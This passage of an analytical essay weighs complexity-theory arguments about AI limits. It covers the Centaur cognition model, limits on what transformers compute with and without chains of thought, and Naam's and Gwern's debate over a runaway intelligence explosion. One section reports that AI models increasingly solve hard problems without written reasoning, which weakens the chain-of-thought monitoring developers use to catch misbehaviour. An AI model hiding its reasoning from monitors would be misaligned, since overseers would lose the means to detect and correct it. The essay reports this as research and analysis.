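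The dilemma counts against the claim that no physical process could feasibly produce any human-level mind. It counts less against the Ingenia argument, which is about matching given samples of behaviour. Natural selection had no samples to match. Human behaviour is whatever one surviving lineage ended up doing, so evolution could not have failed to match a target as Ingenia can.

Children are a better counterexample. A child learns the language and manners of the people nearby, largely from examples of their behaviour, and here the behaviour to be learned exists before the learner does. If thinking is computation, as the paper grants, then a newborn's brain runs a learning method that succeeds on human data within about twenty years. Children do have advantages over Ingenia. They can act and be corrected, and they are born with a lot already in place, which engineers may never reproduce.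 But anyone who defends the proof on these grounds concedes that a learner with the right inductive bias can succeed, and whether engineers can find such a bias is an empirical question.

### A bar just above chance

The theorem is so strong because it sets a low bar, but this also makes it harder to apply to people. If it held for human behaviour, it would rule out even modest success at large sizes. Van Rooij and colleagues therefore say that existing AI systems fall short even of this low bar.

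A few easy situations are enough to clear that bar. In the earlier example, eight of 1,024 possible replies are human-like. Suppose that in one situation out of a hundred, somebody says good morning. A program that answers greetings properly and otherwise picks at random makes a human-like choice 1.77% of the time, which is above the bar of 0.88%. So the argument works only if practically everything people do is impossible for a program to learn to predict. More exactly, the learnable share of situations has to shrink faster than 1/nᵈ for every fixed d as situations get longer. That seems very unlikely, since people say good morning in complicated situations too.

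A program that clears the bar cannot refute the theorem, however, because the theorem is about how the number of steps grows with the size of the situation, and success up to any finite size is compatible with failure at larger ones. Complexity theorists would classify a method as exponential if it took n² steps for situations of up to a billion bits and 2ⁿ steps beyond that, although its users would probably never notice. A method that failed on everything up to a billion bits and took n² steps from there on would count as polynomial, but would have no practical use.

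For the same reason, the theorem doesn't imply that any particular system will fail, so it makes a poor forecast. Van Rooij and colleagues do expect failures to begin somewhere between "trivially simple situations" and human-level complexity. But the proof doesn't determine where simple situations end, so evidence for this prediction has to come from experiments on actual systems.

### Centaur

In the most relevant experiment so far, Binz, Akata and colleagues trained a language model, Centaur, to predict what people do in psychology experiments (*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, *Nature*, 2025). They converted 160 experiments into plain text to create a dataset, Psych-101, which covers 60,092 participants and 10.7 million choices. In one common type of task, the participant chooses repeatedly between slot machines whose payouts are unknown. Other tasks involve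 memory, planning or learning to sort objects into categories.

The team started from Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. They trained it to predict each choice from the instructions and everything so far in that participant's session. They kept the original parameters fixed and trained a small add-on with 0.15% as many parameters. Training took about five days on one processor. They trained on data from 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested on the rest.

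The scores below are negative log-likelihoods. Each is the average, across choices, of minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what the person did. Lower scores are better. A model that gives each of two options a probability of one half scores 0.69.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialised cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
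| Familiar task with a new story (magic carpets, not spaceships) | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three slot machines, after training on two or on more than three | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, which the training data left out | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

A score of 0.44 means that Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64% to what people did. Llama typically gave 56%, and the specialised models, which psychologists had designed for particular kinds of task, gave 57%. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. The result on logical reasoning is harder to interpret. If every response was a choice among five answers, as on the law school admission test that supplied the material, then giving each answer an equal probability would have scored 1.61.

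These scores measure something more demanding than the theorem requires. AI-by-Learning accepts any behaviour that a person might show. Suppose a behaviour is any one of 256 characters and people in some experiment press two of them. Random typing is then human-like 0.78% of the time, and a program that reads the instructions and always presses one of the two permitted keys is human-like every time. On this portion of human behaviour, a program can meet the theorem's requirement without modelling human psychology.

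### What the critics of Centaur found

Critics doubted that Centaur had learned anything about thinking. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) took the four tasks on which it did best and removed the instructions. In another condition, they replaced the instructions with a command always to answer J. Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models did on all four tasks, although a model that followed the new command would have predicted them very badly. Given only the participant's earlier choices, it beat the specialised models on two of the four. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on statistical cues, such as people's tendency to repeat or alternate their answers. They add that it did better with the original text, and that their results don't invalidate the general approach.

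Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, argue that a model can predict people's choices well without behaving like them. In a task where people rarely switch, a model that always predicts they will repeat their last choice can score well, but it would never switch if it played the task itself. They therefore had Centaur make its own choices in a task where the better of two slot machines becomes the worse one halfway through. In some runs Centaur never changed machines, and on average the untuned Llama adapted more like the simulated learner they used for comparison than Centaur did. On the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, where the player has to notice that a hidden rule has changed, Centaur made far more errors than people do.

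The two teams disagree about a third task, in which people explore more when they have more rounds left to play. Binz and colleagues had also let Centaur play this task by itself, and reported that it earned about as much as people (54.1 points against 52.8) and explored in a similar way. Namazova and colleagues looked at how often it chose the better machine as the rounds ran out, and did not find the human pattern. Both findings may be right, because a model can match people's average winnings without playing the way they do.

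Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, tested Centaur outside its usual range. According to a news report from *Science*, reposted as Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025), the model could recall up to 256 digits, where people usually manage about seven, and could be made to give reaction times of one millisecond. In the same report, Federico Adolfi, a co-author of the Ingenia Theorem, predicted that Centaur would be "very easy to break" and called its 160 experiments "a grain of sand in the infinite pool of cognition".

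Other critics agree with van Rooij and Guest that even perfect prediction need not explain anything. *Centaur: A model without a theory* makes this argument, and *Not Even Wrong* (2025) describes Centaur as a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition.

These are serious objections to Centaur as a theory of the mind, but most don't bear on whether it meets the theorem's bar, because AI-by-Learning is defined entirely by behaviour. If people tend to repeat their choices, a program that exploits this gets full credit. The formal test also draws its situations from human life, so predicting a person's next choice from their real history is closer to the test than letting a program build on its own earlier choices. Bowers's results do count, since it would be astonishing for a person to recall 256 digits. They show that Centaur is badly wrong in some situations, but the bar allows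 a program to be wrong in nearly all situations.

### The 2026 follow-up

Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained fourteen smaller models on the same data and used around thirty experiments to test whether the models relied on shortcuts. In one condition, they kept each participant's choices and the layout of the text but replaced what the participant saw and the feedback they received with generic placeholders. This removed 75.7% of what the models had learned and pushed them below chance. The models therefore use the content of the experiments, and a participant's earlier choices can't account for all of their success. This test was broader than Liu and Ding's, but it used different models.

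Model size mattered very little on familiar experiments. With a large enough add-on, a model with 0.6 billion parameters matched Oh and Gobet's reproduction of Centaur, which has 70 billion. Eight comparable models had average scores between 0.509 and 0.537 over 38 tasks. More data helped less and less. For the largest model, successive doublings of the data improved the score by 0.016, 0.013, 0.009 and 0.008.

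This apparent ceiling has little to do with intractability, because people's choices are partly random and no model can predict the random part. Oh and Gobet treat the plateau as an estimate of how predictable people are in these tasks, but they allow that the training method may have missed some structure. If the models are close to that limit, they have learned most of what can be learned about the choices in these experiments.

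On eighteen experiments that were not in the training data, the same eight models ranged from 0.788 to 1.033. Larger models did clearly better, with no sign of a plateau. But only three of the fourteen beat the best general-purpose model in the study, which was not trained on Psych-101 and scored 0.869. This supports Adolfi's complaint about coverage, since learning to predict people in 160 experiments often carries over poorly to other experiments.

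The theorem measures a situation by its length, n, and by that measure these situations are not tiny either. Oh and Gobet report a median session length of 4,183 tokens, or word fragments. At about four characters per token and eight bits per character, that is roughly 130,000 bits. Van Rooij and colleagues could still say that psychology experiments are simple however long their transcripts are, and in an everyday sense that is often true. But to turn the theorem into a prediction about systems like Centaur, they would need a measure of complexity on which these experiments count as small and ordinary life as large, and a proof that uses it.

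## The argument that a language model cannot exceed its own running time

While the Ingenia Theorem is about the computation needed to find a program, *Hallucination Stations* (Sikka and Sikka, 2025) is about the computation needed to run one. A language model does a limited amount of arithmetic for each piece of text it produces, so Sikka and Sikka argue that it can't carry out any task that needs more. They extend the argument to AI agents, which are language models that act with some independence, for example by booking travel or writing software, and conclude that agents can't reliably check one another's work either.

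### Counting operations

Nearly all language models are transformers, a type of neural network that processes text as a sequence of tokens. The network represents each token as a list of d numbers. A step called self-attention compares the tokens with one another, so an input of N tokens requires about N² comparisons, each taking about d operations. Sikka and Sikka take N²·d as the amount of computation in the model's basic operation. This amount depends on the prompt's length but not its difficulty. They report that Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, performs exactly 109,243,372,873 operations on any prompt of 17 tokens, whether it is about renewable energy or contains an algebra puzzle.

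For this model, with d = 3,072, N²·d is only about 890,000. Nearly all of the 109 billion operations come from applying the model's 3.2 billion parameters to each token, at two operations per parameter. N²·d describes how the number of operations grows when prompts become very long, but it greatly underestimates the arithmetic needed for a short one.

Sikka and Sikka conclude in their theorem that a model or agent "will unavoidably hallucinate" when given a prompt of N tokens that contains a task of complexity n³ or higher, where n is smaller than N. The proof cites the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965. The time hierarchy theorem establishes that computers can solve some problems in n³ steps that they can't solve in n², and it doesn't depend on P ≠ NP or any other conjecture. But it only guarantees that such problems exist and doesn't determine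 whether a particular task is one of them.

### The twenty-city tour

Suppose one agent proposes a round trip through 20 cities, and another has to confirm that no shorter trip exists. There are 19!/2 possible trips, or about 6 × 10¹⁶. Sikka and Sikka argue that the second agent would have to compare the proposal with all of them, which is far more work than a model does on one prompt.

They get this figure by excluding every method better than exhaustive search. In 1962, Michael Held and Richard Karp, and independently Richard Bellman, published a method that finds the best routes through small groups of cities and extends them to larger groups. For each group and each city where a route could end, it keeps only the shortest route. With 20 cities this takes about 20² × 2²⁰ steps, or 4 × 10⁸, which is less than 1% of the operations Llama performs on those 17 tokens. The operation count alone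 therefore doesn't rule out Llama finding the shortest trip while processing those tokens, though it also doesn't show that Llama could perform the right operations in the right order.

Other examples in the paper have similar problems. Sikka and Sikka claim that a model can't work out how many strings of length k can be made from n tokens, because listing them takes nᵏ steps. But the answer is nᵏ, which can be calculated without listing the strings. They also point out that the usual way of multiplying two n × n matrices takes n³ multiplications. But a prompt that spells out both matrices contains at least 2n² tokens, so N² is at least 4n⁴. For n = 100, the task takes a million multiplications and N² is at least 400 million, so by their own formula the model has more than enough operations.

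Matrix multiplication is also a counterexample to Sikka and Sikka's claim that checking an answer generally takes as long as finding it. In 1977, Rūsiņš Freivalds showed how to test whether A × B = C by multiplying both sides by a random list of zeros and ones. One test takes about 3n² multiplications and catches a wrong answer at least half the time. For n = 1,000, twenty tests take 60 million multiplications instead of a billion, and miss an error less than once in a million cases. Their claim is more plausible for the salesperson's trip. Adding up 20 distances is enough to confirm that a trip is under 1,000 kilometres, but nobody knows an efficient general way to confirm that it is the shortest.

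### What one pass can compute

A more serious limit on transformers is how many operations they can do *in succession*. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each layer works on the output of the one below. A longer prompt lets each layer do more work in parallel but doesn't add layers.

Suppose someone rearranges five cups n times and asks where each cup ended up. The obvious method is to follow the rearrangements one by one, which takes n steps. A model that answers immediately after reading the question makes only one pass through its layers, so it can't use this method if n is large enough.

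*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) builds on the pair's earlier proof that, in one pass, a transformer can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve with polynomially many gates, some of which can take a majority vote. Most theorists believe that TC⁰ doesn't contain the cup problem, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, every transformer that has to answer in one pass fails on some sufficiently long sequence of rearrangements.

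A *chain of thought*, the intermediate working that a model writes before its answer, removes this limit. Each token that the model writes becomes part of the input to the next pass. The model can write down the positions of the cups after every rearrangement and then only has to work out one rearrangement at a time. Merrill and Sabharwal calculate how much such writing adds:

| Written steps for an input of length n | What a transformer can solve | Example |
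|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ | Can't follow the cups at every length |
| About log n | Only problems that need about log n of memory | Can't always tell whether one-way streets lead from one place to another |
| About n | Anything a machine with a fixed number of internal states can solve, and possibly more | Can follow the cups |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P | Can check the one-way streets, using about n² steps |

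The "can't" entries depend on standard conjectures. The last row means that a transformer with enough room to write can solve every tractable problem. To prove this, Merrill and Sabharwal show how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a long tape. Each token records what the machine wrote and which way it moved. The transformer adds up the moves to find the machine's current position and uses attention to look up what the machine last wrote there.

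Their general result, leaving out a separate limit on memory, is

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ T̃IME(t(n)² + n²)

CoT(t(n)) is the class of problems that some transformer solves with t(n) written steps on inputs of length n. A transformer can simulate a Turing machine with at most one written step for each of the machine's steps. A Turing machine can reproduce the transformer's work in roughly t(n)² + n² steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. This bound is quadratic because each written step uses attention over everything written so far.

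The construction uses a slightly idealised transformer and shows that suitable parameters exist, not that training would find them. Merrill and Sabharwal also warn that running a large model for a polynomial number of passes is probably impractical.

Small models behave much as the theory predicts. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, trained transformers, mostly with four layers, to track between 8 and 128 rearrangements of five objects, using 60 of the 120 possible rearrangements. Models that wrote down every intermediate arrangement succeeded at every length. When the researchers erased these intermediate steps before the model answered, accuracy fell to one in 60, the same as guessing. Models that had learned to answer without writing intermediate steps succeeded only on short sequences, although models with more layers could handle longer ones.

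### From one pass to an agent

Sikka and Sikka doubt that reasoning models, which write long chains of thought, escape their argument, because each pass is still subject to the same bound. That is true, but Merrill and Sabharwal's result shows that many limited passes can together solve a problem that one can't, just as a computer's processor can run a complex program by doing very little in each step.

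Sikka and Sikka also make a better objection, that reasoning models may write far fewer tokens than many tasks require. They cite a study by Apple researchers of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs. A stack of 20 disks takes 1,048,575 moves, so a model that has to write out every move needs at least that many tokens. But this limit depends on how much output someone is willing to pay for, and the same model could write more with a larger budget.

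An agent can also avoid most of the writing by calling other programs. A few lines of code will print all the moves for 20 disks, and a somewhat longer program will run Held and Karp's method on 20 cities. The model only has to write the code, and an ordinary processor runs it for as long as necessary, so the model's own running time no longer limits what the whole system can compute. Sikka and Sikka partly accept this. They say their work is about individual models and that several working together "can obviously achieve higher abilities". But their theorem explicitly covers agents, and an agent that can run code is already more than an individual model.

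Proof checkers do something similar for verification. A checker such as Lean accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the rules. A model that can't verify its own proof can submit it to Lean and try again if Lean rejects it. AI systems have produced major proofs that Lean accepts. But Lean can't check whether the formal statement matches what the user meant. The proof must also be short enough to write down, and most theorists expect that for some large sets of cities, any proof that a trip is the shortest would be too long.

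If every method for solving a problem needs 10¹¹⁶ steps, no combination of models and tools will solve it. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of the theory, cites work that calculates the minimum length of a chain of thought for various natural problems. Sikka and Sikka are right that the total work still has to be done somewhere. But this is also true for people and ordinary computers, and it gives no reason to think that an agent is limited to the amount of work its model does on the prompt.

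### Doing more without writing

In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, reported that models can increasingly solve hard problems without showing their working. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did this with mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best of the earlier models that AISI tested could only solve problems that would take about six minutes. This concerns AISI because developers read a model's written reasoning to catch misbehaviour. Its technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), finds that some properties that make this oversight possible are weakening faster than the institute expected.

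A few weeks earlier, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI had identified some of the causes in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* They found that models reason better without written steps if they have lower *perplexity* after their initial training, meaning they predict text more accurately. Some changes in architecture also help.

A model subject to a fixed bound can still improve this much because the bound is fixed only for a given network as its inputs grow. A network with more layers can do more steps in succession before it fails, and a better-trained network can make better use of the same layers. To follow 64 rearrangements of the cups, for example, a model could combine them in pairs, then combine the 32 results in pairs, and so on, which takes six rounds instead of 64. A model that memorised a useful theorem in training also doesn't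 need to derive it again.

The time a student takes is also a poor measure of how many sequential steps a problem requires. A student may spend half an hour trying one approach after another, whereas a network could try several in parallel. AISI's result therefore doesn't show that GPT-6 Astra has exceeded any theoretical bound, or even how close it has come to one.

He and colleagues also erased the chains of thought of open reasoning models with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters. Accuracy on two sets of competition mathematics problems fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. These models needed their chains of thought, but a stronger model might need them less, because nobody knows the best score a model could get on those problems in a single pass.

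The TC⁰ result may not apply to looped transformers, which send their data through the same layers several times before producing a token. It still applies if the number of loops is fixed, because the network then has a fixed depth, but it doesn't apply in that form if the number can grow with the length of the problem. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) mentions a report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer.

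### Proofs that hallucination is inevitable

Another group of theorems leads to a conclusion much like Sikka and Sikka's without counting operations. In *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024), Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli define hallucination as any difference between a model's answer and the correct answer given by some computable function. They then use a diagonal argument, the technique behind Turing's proof about the halting problem. The argument pairs each model in a list of all possible models with a different question, and defines the correct answer to that question as something other than what the model answers. Every model on the list therefore gets at least one question wrong, no matter how much time it has.

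This proof shows only that each model makes at least one mistake, and the correct answers are constructed to produce those mistakes. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) accepts the theorem but argues that, with enough good training data, errors can be very rare on the questions people are likely to ask. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) studies how often errors must occur when an algorithm sees examples from an unknown language and has to generate new ones. Algorithms can handle more collections of languages if a higher error rate is allowed. But for some collections, an adversary who chooses the examples can keep any algorithm from ever generating a correct string.

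Kalai and colleagues reply in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that a model can decline to answer. A program that used a fixed list of answers and a calculator, and otherwise said "I don't know", would never hallucinate, though it wouldn't be very useful. They blame much of the problem on tests that reward guessing by giving no credit for admitting uncertainty. Xu and colleagues' definition counts "I don't know" as an error whenever a correct answer exists, so their theorem is compatible with this reply. The reply also works against Sikka and Sikka's theorem, since a model that lacks the time to check a 20-city trip can say that it hasn't checked.

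## The argument that hard problems prevent runaway self-improvement

A program that can run for as long as necessary might still be slow to design its own successor. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design a better machine, which could then design a better one again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The science fiction writer Ramez Naam argues that this will not happen, because the difficulty of designing better minds grows faster than the designers' abilities.

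In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, Naam has no doubt that people can build digital minds, and calls the prospect "a big deal". Naam argues against a *hard takeoff*, in which AI systems build better AI systems at ever shorter intervals and leave people far behind almost at once.

### From chemistry to the design of minds

Naam draws an analogy with computational chemistry, where many problems are still hard even though a dollar buys trillions of times more computing power than it did in the 1950s. Modelling a molecule exactly means solving the Schrödinger equation, which is impractical for more than a few electrons, so chemists use approximations. By Naam's account, even the fastest of these take time proportional to N², where N is the size of the system. If designing minds scales the same way, a mind of level 2 might take four times as much work to design as a mind of level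 1. Naam adds in a follow-up post that the work might even grow exponentially, as it does for exact solutions to the travelling salesman problem.

The original version of the argument appeared in early 2014 in a guest post on the novelist Charlie Stross's blog. According to the post, if designing intelligence is an N² problem, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a new AI only 70% as intelligent as itself. If difficulty grows with the square of the intelligence being designed, a designer with twice the team's ability can build something only √2, or about 1.41, times as intelligent as the team, which is about 70% of the AI's own level of 2.

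The calculation uses the wrong starting point. The team was at level 1 and built a machine at level 2, so a designer with twice the team's ability should reach 1.41 times 2, or 2.83, which is 41% above its own level. In an online discussion, ChickenOfDoom asked why a system more intelligent than its makers couldn't at least match their results. Another commenter, CyberByte, explained that Naam had divided by √2 instead of multiplying by it, and pointed to Naam's reply under the original post.

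Naam's updated post corrects the figure. The AI's first successor is now 40% more intelligent than the AI, the next one gains 19%, and the gains keep shrinking, so intelligence levels off at twice the original level. Naam still describes the result as "Not a takeoff."

### A model in which improvement stops

A short equation reproduces the corrected figures. Naam did not publish it, so it is a reconstruction:

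I_next = 2 · I^(1/k)

Here I is a system's ability to do AI research, with the original human team at level 1. The number k measures how steeply the difficulty rises, with k = 2 for Naam's N² case. Paul Baumbart, a reader of Naam's who graphed the argument, used the same definition of intelligence and the same starting assumption, that an entity at level 1 can build one at level 2.

With k = 2, successive systems reach levels 2, 2.83, 3.36, 3.67 and 3.83. The gains are 41%, 19%, 9% and 4%, which match Naam's figures as far as he gives them. Improvement stops at level 4, because 2·√4 = 4. As Naam says, this is double the first AI's level.

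For other values of k above 1, improvement stops at 2 to the power k/(k − 1). Naam wrote in the follow-up post that "almost any non-linear difficulty" prevents a runaway. If k = 1.1, though, improvement stops only at 2,048 times the original team's ability, and the tenth machine is already past level 100, which would look much like an explosion to most people.

The model also makes an assumption unrelated to difficulty, that each system has the same amount of time as the one before and can't use earlier work. A machine at level 4 can therefore, at best, build another machine at level 4. But if it worked on one design for twice as long, it would reach 2·√8, or about 5.7. So the ceiling at level 4 comes from making every generation start from nothing.

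### A model in which research accumulates

Real researchers keep their predecessors' algorithms, software and data. The next model, which is also a calculation for comparison and not Naam's, lets this work accumulate. Suppose that reaching level I takes I^k units of research in total, counting everything done so far, and that a system at level I does I units of research per period. Then

d(I^k)/dt = I, which gives dI/dt = I^(2−k)/k.

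If k = 2, the right-hand side is always ½. A better system does more research, but reaching the next level takes more research by the same factor, so progress continues at a steady pace forever. If k is between 1 and 2, progress speeds up but stays slower than exponential. If k is above 2, it slows down without ever stopping.

| Total research needed to reach level I | Where the first model stops | Growth when research accumulates | Periods to reach level 10 | Periods to reach level 100 |
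|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Never | Exponential | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| I^1.1 | 2,048 | Like the tenth power of time | 2.8 | 6.4 |
| I^1.5 | 8 | Like the square of time | 6.5 | 27 |
| I² | 4 | Linear | 18 | 198 |
| e^(I−1) | 3.1 | Roughly logarithmic | 916 | 10⁴¹ |

Even exponential difficulty does not produce a strict ceiling in this model, but it does produce a practical one, since nobody can wait 10⁴¹ periods. More computers would help up to a point. If the number of copies at work doubled every period, the system would reach level 10 after about 9 periods instead of 916. Reaching level 100 would take only 136 periods, but it would require about 7 × 10⁴⁰ times as many copies as at the start. If designing minds is exponentially hard, Naam is right that no runaway would last long. If it is only quadratically hard, he is still right that there is no runaway, but improvement does not top out as he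 claims.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) studies a more general equation, dA/dt = kA^r, in which A is a system's capability and k is a constant. The model above has the same form, with r equal to 2 minus the difficulty exponent. Growth is linear at r = 0 and exponential at r = 1. Above r = 1, capability goes to infinity in a finite time.

Economists have used a version of this equation in which AI systems do the research and A is their computational efficiency. Doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers that the same computers can run. But new ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out, and researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of one another's efforts. The exponent r is 1 + λ − β, where β measures how fast ideas get harder to find and λ falls below 1 as duplication gets worse. With λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, for example, r is 1.2, so growth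 is faster than exponential despite both kinds of diminishing returns. Naam is right that each step gets harder, but a runaway depends on whether the researchers improve faster than the steps get harder.

The same paper also gives a reason to doubt the most extreme forecasts. Improvement comes in rounds, since somebody has to design, train and test each new system. In 1985 Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI, imagined digital researchers doubling their own speed in two years, then again in one year, then in six months, and so on, so that infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. But if a round can never take less than some minimum time, only finitely many rounds fit into any period, and capability can't become infinite by any date. Growth could still be much faster than exponential. This limit on self-improvement comes from the physical time a round takes and has no connection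 with NP-hardness.

### Where the exponent would come from

The dispute therefore depends on how much research it takes to design a better AI system, and complexity theory doesn't provide that number. A proof that the travelling salesman problem is NP-hard, for example, can't be used to estimate it. Naam presents the link between hard problems and AI design as an analogy, and nobody has defined "design a better mind" precisely enough for it to have a complexity class.

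William Hertling, another science fiction writer, made a related point soon after Naam's posts appeared. In *the singularity is still closer than it appears* (2014), he compared the question to the Drake equation, which estimates the number of civilisations in the galaxy by multiplying several quantities that nobody knows precisely.

Naam's best evidence is Intel, which used tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors that then helped to design the next ones. This feedback loop drove Moore's law, the long-running doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, but each doubling took roughly the same time. Naam reads this as proof that such loops do not take off. Intel's did not, but a constant doubling time is still exponential growth, whereas under the N² model Intel's chips should have topped out early on.

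Intel used faster chips to design still faster ones, but this did not lead to runaway improvement, partly because Moore's law needed more and more money and labour to keep going. Faster chips also did not make Intel's engineers think faster. An AI system that designs chips would run on those chips, so the feedback loop would be tighter than Intel's.

A computer scientist made a similar argument from chess on the blog of Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre. The ratings of chess programs rose roughly linearly while their computing power grew exponentially. The scientist, citing long study of complexity theory, finds it "very plausible" that designing machines has similar diminishing returns. If the rate of improvement is proportional to the logarithm of intelligence, intelligence grows with time T like T log T, which is barely faster than linear. On this view, anyone who predicts an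 intelligence explosion bears the burden of proof.

The chess example depends on the units, however. Chess ratings use the logarithmic Elo scale, on which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one and an 800-point lead means a hundred to one. As *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out, a program that gains points at a steady rate is improving linearly by its rating and exponentially by its odds of beating a fixed opponent. Neither description is more correct. Claims about whether intelligence gets harder to increase are similarly ambiguous unless they specify a scale.

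Baumbart's definition of intelligence as the ability to do AI research partly fixes this. Under that definition, researchers could measure k as how much more work it takes to double a system's output of AI research. A later forum post, *the hard intelligence hypothesis*, proposes that further performance gains get much harder at higher levels. This is Naam's idea stated as a conjecture about the world, so it needs support from data rather than a theorem about intractability.

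Proponents of rapid self-improvement also had little data. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argues that the leading philosophical defences of their view rely on growth assumptions without enough support. This criticism is fair, and it applies equally to assuming that k is below 1 and to assuming that k is 2.

### Hard problems as job security, and as a box

Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, instead concludes from hardness that humans will still have work. In a passage that *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes, he notes that some mathematical problems are so complicated that they will always be challenging or even impossible for computers. He says that people who can push forward the boundary of such problems "need never fear for lack of work". He sees intelligence, too, as a collection of tasks of widely differing complexity, so he expects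 that computers will do a growing range of jobs better than humans, but that a growing range of work will also remain for humans.

This claim about the division of labour holds only if people are better than machines at the work that remains. Computational hardness gives no reason to think they are, since it limits people too. Myhrvold's own examples of what machines had already mastered were chess and Go, whose generalised versions are at least as hard as the problems that are supposed to keep people employed. AI systems have since produced major proofs in mathematics as well.

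Keith Adams, who worked at Facebook's AI research lab when it began in 2013, uses hardness to argue against fears of superintelligence. In *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, Adams (2026) complains that people who predict catastrophe reason about "intelligence" without a definition that would let them prove anything. Hardness has such a definition, and it applies to every program, however clever. Adams therefore suggests building obstacles around AI out of hard problems, as cryptographers do to protect messages. Even if nobody does this, Adams argues, hard problems are so common that AI systems "will probably find themselves boxed in", just as people do.

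Adams is right that a superintelligence would not be a god, and that arguments about it often assume it has unlimited computing power. But people face the same computational limits and have still achieved a great deal. The argument would be reassuring only if it showed that these limits are close to the human level, and Adams doesn't estimate where they are. Adams also doesn't argue that self-improvement must slow down. An AI that never solved an NP-hard problem exactly could still double its abilities every year for a long time.

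### Gwern's reply

*Complexity no Bar to AI*, by the essayist Gwern, responds to Naam and Myhrvold together. Gwern first fills in the steps needed to get from complexity theory to the conclusion that AI will have only small effects:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent has to solve are NP-hard or worse.
2. An agent can solve such tasks only when they are small.
3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger tasks than the others.
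4. Solving slightly larger tasks brings only slightly greater rewards.
5. Slightly greater rewards have only small consequences in the long run.

Gwern grants that the argument's conclusion follows from its steps, but thinks that every step is questionable or false and that the argument fails if any step fails.

Agents rarely need exact answers to the hardest instances of a problem. Gwern adds that machines can take on tasks that nobody would try to do by hand. For example, the neural network PlaNet estimates where on Earth a photograph was taken. How quickly such a task gets harder as it grows matters little if people were never going to do it.

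Complexity classes ignore constant factors, so two agents can face the same growth in difficulty and still differ enormously in speed. Gwern expects better code and specialised hardware to let one agent handle inputs several times larger than another's. This is a good answer for tasks that take polynomial time but a poor one for exponential tasks, because even a much faster machine can handle only slightly larger instances of those. For exponential tasks, Gwern also has to rely on the point about worst cases and argue that few important tasks are exponentially hard in the form in which agents meet them.

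Gwern's most direct answer to Naam is that Naam's follow-up post holds the amount of computation fixed. With a fixed budget, each gain in intelligence is smaller than the last. Equivalently, each doubling of intelligence takes more computing than the last, but that doesn't imply that progress will stop or even slow down. An intelligent system could buy, earn or build more computers. It could also copy itself, which is enough to refute the original 70% figure, because a copy is 100% as intelligent as the system that made it.

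Gwern uses brains as an example of diminishing returns that did not prevent dramatic results. A fly has about 250,000 neurons and a mouse 71 million, but it is hard to argue that a mouse is 284 times smarter. A cat has about 760 million, and a human 86 billion. Each additional neuron presumably contributed less than the ones before, yet humans have travelled to the Moon. The comparison is loose, since brains differ in more than size, but it distinguishes the resources a gain requires from the difference it makes, which Naam's argument does not.

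A small advantage can decide a competition. A horse can win a race by a fraction of a second, and a shipping company that cuts its costs by 1 or 2% may beat rivals whose whole profit margin is a few percent. Advantages also accumulate over repeated contests. Ignoring draws, a player who wins 55% of single games will win a match of 101 games about 84% of the time. A larger lead takes fewer games to become decisive. Gwern calculates that Komodo, a leading chess program in 2016 with a lead of 476 Elo points over Magnus Carlsen at his best, would have scored about 94% per game against him and won 99.8% of five-game matches.

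The point about small advantages answers people who expect AI to have minor effects. Naam claimed only that there would be no hard takeoff, and a decisive advantage in chess or shipping doesn't contradict that. Gwern replies that neither Good nor Vernor Vinge, who popularised the idea of a technological singularity, required intelligence to increase forever. They thought it would end up far above the human level. Even if Naam's N² model is right, the process ends with a machine four times as good at AI research as the entire team that started it, and the machine's owners could run as many copies as they had computers for.

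Gwern also quotes Aaronson's argument that a dangerous machine would need only "imperfect heuristics better than the imperfect heuristics" that people got from evolution, not a way to solve arbitrary NP problems in polynomial time. We can learn very little from complexity theory about how good imperfect heuristics can be, because they succeed by exploiting the particular instances that come up. The same reasoning applies to AI research, where engineers have never found the best possible neural network for any substantial task and each new generation of systems only has to be better than the last.

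### A complexity theorist's partial dissent

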